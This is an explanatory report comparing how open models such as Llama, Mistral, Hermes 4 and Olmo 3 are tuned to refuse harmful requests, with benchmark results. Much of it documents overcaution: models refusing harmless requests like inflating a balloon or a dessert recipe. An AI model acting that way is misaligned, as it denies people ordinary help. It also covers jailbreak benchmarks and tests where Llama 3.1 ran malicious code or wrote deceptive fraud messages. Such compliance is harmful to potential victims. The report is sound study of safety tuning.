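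Adding safety data hardly changed general ability. On part of AlpacaEval, a judge preferred the tuned model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 30% of the time without safety data, 34% with 500 safety examples and 33% with 2,000. These differences are within the margin of error, so they don't establish a gain.

The form of the examples mattered as well as their number. Refusals learned from one kind of phrasing carried over only partly to another. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained to refuse such instructions.

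Training on the wrong kind of data can also make a model refuse poorly. MPT-7B-chat, whose training included the Anthropic comparisons, often answered malicious instructions by saying that it didn't understand the question. Such evasions are common in that dataset, and Anthropic warns against training chat models on it. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, MPT-7B-chat averaged 1.65, while LLaMA trained with 500 purpose-made safety examples averaged 1.22.

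Needless refusals increased with the amount of safety data. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples needlessly refused more than half of 50 harmless XSTest questions, such as where to shoot a photo. In comparisons by hand, the researchers often preferred the answers of the model trained without safety data. They suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests that look harmful. Without such examples, a model can get every training example right by reacting to words like "shoot" and "kill".

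### Why an apology teaches the wrong lesson

Kim and Kim found another cause in the wording of the refusals. About nine in ten responses in the safety data from Bianchi and colleagues give a stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then a reason, such as that the act is illegal or could injure someone. Kim and Kim separated the apology from the reason.

They trained each of four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples. The safety data had three versions with the same harmful requests. One version kept both the apology and the reason, one kept only the apology, and one kept only the reason. In each table cell, the first figure is for training with both parts and the second is for training with the reason alone.

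| Base model | AdvBench requests helped | MaliciousInstruct requests helped | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% → 2% | 2% → 6% | 39% → 71% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1% → 4% | 0% → 6% | 49% → 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1% → 0% | 3% → 3% | 44% → 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2% → 3% | 2% → 3% | 37% → 65% |

Removing the apology from the training responses made every model answer many more harmless requests. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained with apologies said it couldn't give information that might cause harm and urged caution when handling balloons. The model trained only on reasons explained how to inflate one. When asked how to blow up a house, the reasons-only model refused in words that a count of stock phrases would miss, saying that this was illegal and dangerous and suggesting a licensed professional for any problems with the building.

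Harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose slightly in three of the four models, including by four points in Llama. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, Llama's rate rose only from 0% to 2%. The rise may be real, but it is much smaller than the 32-point gain on harmless questions.

Part of that gain comes from the scoring. The judge counted any reply with an apology or an ethical warning as a refusal, even if the reply went on to answer the question, which penalises a model that has learned to apologise before helping. But another version of the experiment suggests that the effect goes well beyond scoring. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!", a friendly phrase with no hint of refusal, in front of every reason, the Llama model answered only 44% of the harmless requests, a drop nearly as large as the one the apology caused.

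The likely explanation is that a fixed opening gives the model a shortcut. If all the safety examples start with the same words, the model learns to choose between that opening and an ordinary answer at the first token, and a single alarming word in the request can be enough to trigger the opening and the refusal that follows it. Without a fixed opening, the first words of the answer have to address the particular request.

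Several of Kim and Kim's other results fit this account:

- Moving the apology to the end of the response raised Llama's share of harmless requests answered from 39% to 60%.
- Using 15 different apologies in place of one raised it to 55%.
- Reasons that named the act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") raised it to 80%, compared with 66% for vague reasons about "this kind of behaviour".
- When only the training requests containing the word "shoot" got an apology, the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. Apologies tied to other words left it at 88% or 90%.

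The wording also changes the effect of adding safety data. When the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the share of harmless requests answered by the Llama model trained only on apologies fell from 48% to 16%, while the one trained only on reasons stayed at about 70%. The Gemma and Qwen models trained only on reasons did answer fewer, by 8 and 11 percentage points. So the amount of safety data alone doesn't explain the exaggerated refusals that Bianchi and colleagues saw at 2,000 examples, and a developer with better examples can probably use more of them.

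After training on these small datasets, with or without the apology, the Llama models still helped with an average of about a fifth of the requests on four benchmarks that include disguised or adversarial requests, compared with 2% on AdvBench. Kim and Kim found no consistent loss in general ability, but Qwen scored 69% on a school mathematics test after training on the reasons alone and 76% after training on both the reasons and the apology.

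Tuning Mistral 7B v0.3 with 256 safety examples in the usual format brought its compliance on AdvBench down to 1%. Mistral's own Instruct version of the same model complied with 69% of the requests. The base model could evidently learn to refuse, so the difference must come from how the company chose to tune it.

### The case for leaving refusals out

In its launch statement, Mistral AI said it looked forward to working with others on guardrails, and did not present the missing refusals as a virtue. On the same day, it made a broader case for open models in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), describing open development as "the surest path to fight censorship and bias". The company argued that a closed service leaves the provider in full control of what the model writes, while an open model lets the people who build an application choose the guardrails and editorial tone they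 want without having to accept the provider's choices and biases.

On this view, safeguards belong in the application, and Mistral's later products take the same approach. In *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), the company called system-level guardrails critical and released a separate classifier for harmful text. Its documentation recommends that developers set their own moderation rules when they send requests to its hosted models. A children's tutor and a tool for crime novelists could then use the same model with different limits.

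Nous Research, an American developer of open models, goes further and treats a low refusal rate as a goal. In August 2025 it released Hermes 4, which is built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and announced it as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". *Hermes 4 14B*, the model card for the smallest version, describes it as "aligned to you". In a copy of the card hosted by FriendliAI, the company says its mission is to make open, steerable models that can produce the full range of human expression and that users can align to their own values.

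This objection is to the developer deciding on the user's behalf. Nous's supporters also have a practical complaint. In VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT*, a commentator named Shaughnessy calls disclaimers and excessive caution "annoying as hell" and says they hurt innovation. The complaint is understandable when a chatbot lectures a user for asking how to kill a Linux process.

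To measure its progress, Nous built RefusalBench, a benchmark of 166 requests in 32 categories that other models commonly refuse. A model scores higher by helping, except in three categories where it scores higher by refusing. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives Hermes 4 a score of 57.1 in reasoning mode, compared with 5.6 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The three exceptions show that Nous also wants its models to refuse some requests, though far fewer than OpenAI does, which makes "neutral" a questionable name for the result.

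### The case for a safe default

Bianchi and colleagues argue that developers should make safety a central part of instruction tuning, because the better a model follows instructions, the easier it is to get harmful content from it. They say that adding a few hundred refusals to the training data takes almost no effort, raises the barrier to misuse and leaves general ability intact, though they don't claim it will stop an expert.

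The strength of this argument depends on who downloads the model. A determined fraudster can pick a model with few refusals or train them out of one that has them. But many people run a model as it comes, and its default behavior mostly affects them. Someone who sets up a homework helper for a school may not know that the model needs a moderation prompt, and Mistral's plan works only if that person installs the safeguards.

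A safe default has drawbacks for these people too. The small safety datasets left even the best of Kim and Kim's models refusing or hedging on a fair share of harmless questions. The developers' own versions do better. By the same strict scoring, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 85% of the harmless XSTest requests and helped with only 7% of the harmful AdvBench requests. The other 15% of the XSTest requests, which sound alarming but are innocent, got a refusal or an unwanted warning. Such requests are a small part of ordinary use, so this seems a reasonable tradeoff for a general-purpose assistant. It may not be for a novelist or a security researcher, and the case for a permissive model is much stronger for them.

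Developers of permissive models can at least be open about what they are releasing. A critic of the Mistral release, quoted on Slashdot, complained that the company hadn't mentioned safety in its public communications, and said that developers who intend to share an unmoderated model should say so from the start. Mistral said so only after the release. Nous was open about it with Hermes 4, promoting the model's low refusal rate as one of its main selling points.

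## Llama 2-Chat and Llama 3: safety work inside chat tuning

In July 2023, two months before Mistral 7B came out, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with refusals already trained in. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described the safety tuning step by step, in more detail than any developer of a large open model had before. Much more capable open models have since replaced Llama 2-Chat, and Meta later changed several of the steps. The paper remains useful because it shows which decisions make a model refuse more and which make it refuse the wrong things.

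Meta released Llama 2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, along with the base models. It held back a 34-billion-parameter version because Meta hadn't had enough time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. Meta did not release the safety data or reward models, so outsiders can follow the method but can't reproduce it exactly.

### Guidelines and written examples

Meta first sorted the risks its annotators should look for into illicit and criminal activities (such as theft), hateful and harmful activities (such as discrimination or encouraging self-harm), and unqualified advice on medicine, money or law. It also listed styles of questioning, so that the data would include more than blunt requests.

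The guidelines also required a good reply to deal with any immediate danger first, then explain the risks to the user, then add further information if possible. Where a prompt could lead to a problematic reply, annotators had to put harmlessness ahead of being informative or helpful. OpenAI had told InstructGPT's labellers to do the opposite during training.

For SFT, annotators wrote prompts that might provoke unsafe behaviour and a safe answer to each. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, the model generalised well, and its safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so the team stopped collecting demonstrations and moved to preference training. This fits the later result from Bianchi and colleagues, who needed only 500 to 1,000 safety examples to make a smaller model much less harmful.

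In the safety demonstration printed in the paper, a user asks for a brutal roast of themselves, with swearing. The annotator's answer apologises, says that hurting someone's feelings on purpose is never acceptable, and suggests constructive feedback instead. It's hard to see who this request would harm, so the example teaches the model to refuse something fairly innocent. The answer also opens with the kind of stock apology that Kim and Kim later linked to needless refusals.

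### A separate reward model for safety

For the preference data, annotators again wrote provocative prompts, then compared answers from different versions of the model and chose the safer one. They also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the pairs only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

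A comparison only ranks two answers. In a third of the pairs both answers were harmful, so the reward model learned to prefer the less harmful one. Meta added a term to the loss that also trained it to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. At a cutoff of 0.5, this raised the share of unsafe answers it identified from 73.0% to 90.4%.

Touvron and colleagues kept the safety reward model separate from the helpfulness one because the two goals can conflict, as Anthropic had found a year earlier. They trained the safety model on Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, plus 10% helpfulness data, which made it better at ranking two safe answers. When annotators considered one answer significantly safer, the safety model matched their choice 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%. Across all the safety test pairs, the figures were 64.5% and 62.8%, and neither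 model did much better than chance when the answers were close.

### The rule that combines the two scores

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer. Meta combined the two scores with this rule:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag, or if } r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

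Here x is the prompt, y is the model's answer, and r_safe and r_help are the safety and helpfulness scores, both between 0 and 1. Meta tagged prompts that might draw an unsafe reply. For those prompts, only the safety score counts. For all other prompts, the helpfulness score counts unless the safety score is below 0.15, in which case the safety score counts instead.

The first two rows of the table use scores that the paper gives for real answers, and the third is invented.

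| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward with a tag | Reward without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how people set up a Ponzi scheme | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Refuses to help a dealer sell cars that don't run | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Writes a scam email (invented) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The scam email gets almost no reward with or without a tag, because its safety score is below the threshold. The Ponzi explanation clears the threshold, so its reward depends on the tag. If the prompt is tagged, helpfulness doesn't count, and a refusal with a high safety score would get a much higher reward than the explanation. Training would then push the model away from giving an explanation that any encyclopaedia contains.

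On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 caught only 55% of the unsafe answers, though 89% of the answers that scored below it were unsafe. Meta therefore had to rely heavily on the tags to cover the rest.

Before using the chosen score r, Meta converted it to ln(r/(1 − r)), which spreads out values close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.21 becomes about −1.3, and 0.98 becomes about 3.9. Meta then standardised the results and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

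Meta trained most of the five versions of the model with rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that answer. The last version added PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller models trained on its output, so their refusals are partly copied from the larger model's.

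The paper shows how two versions of the model responded to a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early SFT version wrote a plea from a robbed traveller. The final version refused, called scam emails unethical and potentially illegal, and suggested honest ways to communicate. These versions differ in more than safety training. A better-controlled comparison used two intermediate checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts during RLHF and one without. The checkpoint trained with those prompts gave far fewer answers with safety scores near zero, and its helpfulness scores were nearly the same.

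### Context distillation

Context distillation builds the effect of a safety system prompt, like the one Mistral recommended, into the model's parameters. Meta put a safety instruction, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before an adversarial prompt and had the model answer. Meta then removed the instruction and trained the model to give the same answer to the adversarial prompt alone. This training uses the same loss as SFT, but the model generated the target answers itself.

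Meta also wrote instructions for particular kinds of risk. For fraud and other crimes, it instructed the model to decline, say that helping would violate its policy, and suggest any legal alternatives. These tailored instructions raised safety scores more than general ones.

Context distillation can make good answers worse. One user asked whether the Republican Party has an elephant as its symbol because its members are fat and lazy. Without context distillation, the model said no and traced the symbol to a cartoon by Thomas Nast. With it, the model objected to political stereotyping and never explained the elephant. Meta therefore used the method only on adversarial prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. This reduces the problem, but an evasive answer can still get through if the reward model gives it the higher score.

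### More safety data, and what it did to both scores

Touvron and colleagues also tested how the amount of safety data affects a model. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on six mixtures, each combining the same set of about 0.9 million helpfulness samples with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 0.1 million safety samples. Safety data made up at most about a tenth of a mixture.

As the safety data increased, the mean safety score rose substantially and the very low scores gradually disappeared. The mean helpfulness score stayed about the same, perhaps because there was already so much helpfulness data. But both scores came from Meta's own reward models, so anything the safety reward model scored too highly would have counted as an improvement.

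Three of the paper's examples show that this happened. In the first, a user wants jokes for a comedy roast. In the second, a user asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. In the third, a user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. Each cell gives the safety score, then the helpfulness score.

| Share of safety data used | Comedy roast | Dessert | Pizza |
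|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.18 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.62 / 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.91 / 0.48 | 0.83 / 0.11 | 0.74 / 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.94 / 0.41 | 0.89 / 0.09 | 0.44 / 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.93 / 0.38 | 0.92 / 0.07 | 0.70 / 0.04 |

With 10% of the safety data, the model wrote the roast jokes and added a reminder not to hurt anyone. With 50%, it refused. No version recognised the dessert, although the model trained with 1% of the data took it for food. With 100%, the model warned against sexual activity with a pan, and that answer got the highest safety score of the five. Playing the pizza lover, the model accepted the invitation at every level below 100%. With all the safety data, it declined and objected to the user calling pineapple on pizza an "abomination".

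Meta separately measured false refusals with a classifier. As the amount of safety data increased, the false refusal rate on ordinary helpfulness prompts rose from 0.006% to about 0.05% (from one refusal to eight). On 210 borderline prompts, which were harmless but contained alarming words, it rose from 15% to 27%. The model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, treating it as a drug. It also refused to explain how to make a "bomb drink" for a party.

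Eight refusals in a test set of roughly 16,000 prompts are too few to noticeably lower an average, which helps explain why mean helpfulness looked unharmed. That 0.05% refusal rate is the better guide to everyday use, but the 27% rate on the hard cases shows how poorly the model handled them. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that in some instances "our safety tuning goes too far".

### Base and chat versions compared

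Meta ran the base and chat models on two public tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and the score is the share of answers that are both true and informative. ToxiGen prompts the model with sentences about 13 minority groups, and the score is the share of responses that a classifier labels toxic. Each cell gives the base model's score first, then the chat model's.

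| Model | TruthfulQA (higher is better) | ToxiGen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.3% → 57.0% | 21.3% → 0.00% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.9% → 62.2% | 26.1% → 0.00% |
| Llama 2 34B | 43.5% → 67.2% | 21.2% → 0.02% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.2% → 64.1% | 24.6% → 0.01% |
| Falcon 7B | 26.0% → 28.0% | 14.5% → 7.9% |
| MPT 7B | 29.1% → 30.0% | 22.3% → 16.3% |

Tuning almost eliminated toxic text from Llama 2, but only halved it in Falcon and cut it by about a quarter in MPT. But neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model that declines to continue a hateful passage produces no toxic text, so ToxiGen can't distinguish a thoughtful reply from a blanket refusal.

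Meta also had people rate replies to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were comparable to or lower than those of the other models. Falcon's rate was close to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, largely because its replies were only a sentence or two long, which left little room for harmful content. Raters found many of Falcon's replies safe but unhelpful.

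The comparison may also have favoured Llama 2-Chat. In its human evaluations, Meta gave Llama 2-Chat, Falcon and ChatGPT a system prompt with instructions to answer safely and avoid harmful content. It gave MPT and Vicuna their own prompts, with instructions to show qualities such as honesty and politeness. If the safety test used the same prompts, it measured both built-in safety and the effect of a safety instruction.

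Red teaming gives some further evidence of progress during development. More than 350 people took part over several months. The average number of prompts each tester found per hour that drew a violating reply from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Meta trained on the results, so some of the improvement may be specific to these testers' methods.

### Why Meta left toxic text in the pretraining data

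Meta removed some sites with a lot of personal information from Llama 2's pretraining data. It didn't filter out toxic text, because it wanted the base model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, which requires some exposure to it. Heavy filtering can also remove harmless text by or about minority groups. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the English documents in the pretraining data as probably toxic.

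Touvron and colleagues add that models with less aggressively filtered pretraining data needed fewer examples to reach reasonable safety. This is plausible if tuning mostly teaches a model to refuse what it can already recognise as harmful, as Response Tuning suggests. A model trained on a lot of text about fraud and abuse should be better at recognising them. But Touvron and colleagues give no numbers for the claim, and *Safety Pretraining* takes the opposite approach, rewriting harmful pages before pretraining.

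The choice also makes the base model riskier. Meta warned that developers should deploy Llama 2 only after significant safety tuning, but nothing in a downloaded base model enforces that.

For Llama 3, Meta did filter the pretraining data, removing websites likely to contain unsafe content, domains that its own safety standards ranked as harmful, and known adult sites. It didn't report whether the model needed more safety examples as a result, so the claim about Llama 2 remains untested.

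### Llama 3: training against needless refusals

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, describes safety tuning for both a low violation rate and a low false refusal rate. All its results are for Llama 3.1, which has versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Meta replaced PPO with DPO and ran six rounds of SFT and DPO, using a reward model to choose the best answers for SFT.

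The most important change was probably that Meta trained Llama 3 on borderline prompts, which resemble harmful ones but have a safe and helpful answer. It had used such prompts only to test Llama 2. One of Meta's examples begins "How can I steal the spotlight from my bestie". Bianchi and colleagues had suspected that a lack of such examples caused their models' exaggerated refusals. Meta used a larger proportion of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas, and found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than its quantity.

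Meta also changed how the model refuses. In several of the paper's examples, Llama 2-Chat opens with "I can't satisfy your request, I'm just an AI" and then lectures the user. For Llama 3, the team wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals, rewrote older safety data to match it, and used a classifier to check the results. It also limited overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" in its general training data. The aim was to improve the user experience, but Kim and Kim's experiments suggest that fewer stock apologies may also have reduced false refusals.

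The data mix varied by model size. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach similar safety. Larger models were better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones, so they could have a low violation rate with fewer false refusals. A developer who trains a small model on a large model's data mix may therefore get a less safe model, and adding safety data to compensate is likely to cause more false refusals than it would in the large model.

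For DPO, the team included pairs of answers to both adversarial and borderline prompts. DPO worked best when the two answers in a pair were nearly orthogonal, meaning their numerical representations had almost nothing in common. Presumably, a clear refusal and a full harmful answer would form such a pair, unlike two refusals with slightly different wording.

### How often Llama 3 complies and refuses

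Meta built private benchmarks with more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. It published violation and false refusal rates only as charts, with competitors' names removed, because outsiders couldn't reproduce the results. Without any filter, Llama 3.1 405B had a significantly lower violation rate than a competing open model, but a higher false refusal rate. The team says that Llama 3 balances helpfulness and harmlessness much better than Llama 2. The changes in the data make this plausible, but the safety results section doesn't compare the two generations directly.

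The exact figures in the paper are for the effect of adding Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that checks prompts and replies.

| What Llama Guard 3 checks (English, 405B model) | Change in violation rate | Change in false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | −76% | +95% |
| Replies only | −75% | +25% |
| Prompts and replies | −86% | +102% |

These are relative changes. If the model alone had a violation rate of 10% and a false refusal rate of 5% (invented figures), filtering both prompts and replies would bring them to 1.4% and about 10%. Someone who runs the downloaded model without the filter would therefore get about seven times the violation rate of the protected system. Filtering only the replies prevents most of the same violations and adds far fewer false refusals.

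Absolute rates on public tests come from outside researchers. Kim and Kim measured some of these rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and others have since compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with those of four other model families.

Safety training in English did not transfer readily to other languages, so Meta collected safety data for each supported language. Using Llama Guard to check both prompts and replies cut violations by 77% in German but only 48% in Italian. Conversations with very long inputs also needed their own safety training examples.

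The largest model was not always the safest. When asked to run malicious code, Llama 3.1 405B complied 10.4% of the time and the 70B version 3.8%. In another test, both models played a fraudster trying to deceive a victim simulated by a language model. A judge model counted 14% of the 405B model's attempts as successful and 24% of the 70B model's. With no people as victims or judges, these figures are weak evidence about fooling real people, but they do show that models with this much safety tuning will still write deceptive messages in some settings.

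### Llama 4 and Muse: less about the recipe

Meta released the open models Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 without a technical report, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes. Meta has therefore published no equivalent of Llama 2's reward threshold and data-scaling experiment, or of Llama 3's study of data mixes by model size.

The model card, a shorter document published with the weights, covers safety in general terms. ConductAtlas' *Red Teaming and Critical Risk Evaluation* quotes a passage in which Meta says it uses what it learns from red teaming "to improve our benchmarks and safety tuning datasets". Meta lists child safety, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials as areas of special attention. According to ConductAtlas' *System-Level Protections Recommendation*, Meta also says in the card that Llama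 4 is not designed to run on its own and recommends adding filters such as Llama Guard.

Llama 2's pretraining data contained no Meta user data, but Llama 4's included public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's interactions with Meta AI, the company's chatbot, according to the copy of the model card in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. If those interactions included the chatbot's replies, Llama 4's base model may have learned some refusals before any chat tuning, which would make it harder to tell what the tuning added.

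The missing report was part of a wider decline in disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025. The index covers much more than safety tuning. Its 2025 edition also added new criteria, which may explain part of the fall in the average. Meta's drop in rank is more informative because all six companies faced the same criteria in each edition.

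Meta then stopped releasing weights for a while. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed, and *Life After Llama* calls it a pivot away from the open-weights strategy. Meta also published a new kind of disclosure, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which evaluates chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, as well as the model's content safety and behaviour. Its risk assessment covers Muse Spark as deployed within Meta AI. Such a report can include more about dangerous capabilities than the Llama 2 paper did, but an assessment of a hosted service doesn't show how safe the model would be without the safeguards around it.

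Meta returned to open weights on August 10, 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model meant to run on people's own computers. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as distilled from Muse. Verdict reports that Meta trained the model to match Muse Spark's output probabilities during pretraining, and later used SFT, further distillation and reinforcement learning on general, reasoning, coding and agentic tasks. Meta says it assessed the model for open-weight release. Some of Muse Glimmer's refusals may come from Muse Spark through distillation, but this outline of the training doesn't show how many, or how much safety data Meta added.

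On the same day, Meta promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). A month earlier, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had placed the previous version at the company's "high risk" threshold before mitigations and at "moderate or lower" after several layers of mitigation. Any of those layers that run outside the model would not be included with the downloaded weights.

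## Olmo 3: what each tuning stage adds and removes

Outsiders can't tell how much safety data Meta used for its recent models or at which stage it took effect. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), by contrast, released Olmo 3 in late 2025 with its training data, code and checkpoints from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also reports safety scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so readers can see which stages increased refusals and which reduced them.

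### Where the safety data came from

Olmo 3 reuses the safety prompts of Tülu 3, Ai2's earlier recipe for tuning Llama 3.1. Lambert and colleagues took those prompts from three datasets. WildJailbreak consists of synthetic requests, some direct and some disguised to get past a model's refusals. WildGuardMix adds prompts from real conversations and examples written by annotators. CoCoNot covers requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, often for reasons other than harm. Such a request may leave out necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, have no settled answer, or treat the model as a person.

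The Tülu 3 team had GPT-4o write new answers where the originals came from a weaker model, as in WildGuardMix. The team also removed about 1% of the prompts in WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak because they overlapped with its safety tests.

| Prompts used | Tülu 3 SFT | Olmo 3 7B Think SFT | Olmo 3 Instruct SFT | Olmo 3 Think DPO | Olmo 3 Instruct DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 10,227 | 10,957 | 927 | 2,203 |
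| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 38,315 | 49,373 | 5,338 | 12,037 |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 41,100 | 49,965 | 5,616 | 12,431 |
| Share of all prompts | 11.8% | 4.0% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 10.3% |

Ettinger and colleagues list no safety dataset for reinforcement learning. Safety data makes up a smaller share of SFT in Olmo 3 than in Tülu 3, mainly because Olmo 3 uses more than twice as many examples in total.

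The data also includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which Bianchi and colleagues suspected were too rare in their own data. Lambert and colleagues report that such prompts, including those in CoCoNot, helped prevent needless refusals, but they don't quantify the effect. Some of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts place an innocent request inside the same kind of elaborate set-up that disguises an attack. A model trained on both kinds can't rely on the set-up alone to identify an attack.

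### Tülu 3 with and without safety data

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues measured what the three safety datasets contributed by running SFT on Llama 3.1 8B with the full data mix, then again without those datasets. The average score over six safety tests was 93.1 with the safety data and 74.7 without it. Most other skills barely changed. Removing the safety data moved the score on a general knowledge test from 62.1 to 62.0 and the score on school mathematics from 76.2 to 76.9.

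A score of 74.7 is high for a model trained without safety data, since a model that refused nothing would score zero on several of these tests. OpenAI models wrote many of the remaining answers, so the data probably still contained some of those models' refusals, as Vicuna's training data did.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the whole dataset complied with 1.7% of disguised harmful requests and refused 1.6% of disguised harmless ones in the paper's own test. This shows that one model can keep both errors low, although it is a best case because the training and test prompts had the same origin.

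### Two assistants from one base model

Ai2 trained two main assistants from each Olmo 3 base model. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Instruct's SFT starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the two share their first stage. Ai2 found that this made Instruct better at general tasks without making its answers longer.

Think and Instruct were trained on answers from different teacher models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists two teachers for Think's SFT, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, whereas Instruct's data leaves out the reasoning and includes answers from several OpenAI models. DeepSeek R1 generated Think's answers to the safety prompts. The SFT data for Think and Instruct therefore paired many of the same harmful requests with different replies.

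Ettinger and colleagues tested both assistants on WildJailbreak's test set, which has 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 disguised harmless ones. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts it did not refuse. Higher is better for both.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 80.9 / 88.1 | 72.5 / 96.4 | 69.1 / 98.0 |
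| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 83.5 / 86.9 | 51.5 / 99.6 | 60.5 / 98.8 |
| Think 7B | 23.4 / 99.1 | 27.5 / 98.5 | 39.0 / 98.8 |
| Think 32B | 17.6 / 99.2 | 17.5 / 99.6 | 25.6 / 99.7 |
| Think 32B with longer reinforcement learning (version 3.1) | same model | same model | 71.7 / 92.3 |

The biggest change in the 7B models came in Instruct's SFT, which started from a Think model. Refusals rose from 23.4% to 80.9% of the harmful prompts and from 0.9% to 11.9% of the harmless ones.

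The later stages reversed part of this. Instruct 7B failed to refuse about 380 of 2,000 harmful prompts after SFT and about 620 in its final version. It refused about 30 of 250 harmless prompts after SFT and 5 in its final version. The two error rates added up to 31 percentage points after SFT, 31 after DPO and 33 at the end, so the later stages mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other.

The scores come from WildGuard, a classifier that labels each reply as a refusal or not, so a safe answer to a harmful prompt counts against the model if it isn't a refusal. Instruct 7B answered 31% of the harmful prompts on this test without refusing, but its rate of harmful compliance could be well below that.

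### Results on the other safety tests

The other tests help show whether the model became less safe or only refused less. HarmBench, which contains mostly plain harmful requests, and WildGuard-Test count any safe reply, not only refusals. Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger count refusals of disguised requests. StrongReject also contains mostly disguised requests, but a different classifier grades how harmful each reply is. Each cell gives the scores after SFT, after DPO and at the end of tuning.

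| Test | A high score means | Instruct 7B | Think 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Safe replies to harmful requests | 87.7 → 94.3 → 94.9 | 67.8 → 72.7 → 75.4 |
| WildGuard-Test | Safe replies to adversarial prompts | 98.8 → 99.8 → 99.6 | 90.2 → 93.9 → 93.8 |
| XSTest | Unsafe prompts refused, safe ones answered | 91.3 → 93.1 → 93.2 | 91.6 → 91.6 → 90.9 |
| Do-Anything-Now | Disguised harmful requests refused | 90.0 → 82.9 → 75.2 | 19.3 → 19.6 → 23.4 |
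| JailbreakTrigger | Disguised harmful requests refused | 84.8 → 85.2 → 79.2 | 64.8 → 65.2 → 72.0 |
| StrongReject | Little harmful content in replies | 93.5 → 89.2 → 88.1 | 74.8 → 75.5 → 79.0 |
| BBQ | Right answers to questions that invite stereotypes | 74.3 → 75.5 → 79.0 | 86.6 → 84.8 → 89.2 |
| WMDP | Wrong answers to questions on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking | 47.2 → 45.3 → 45.5 | 46.4 → 43.4 → 42.7 |

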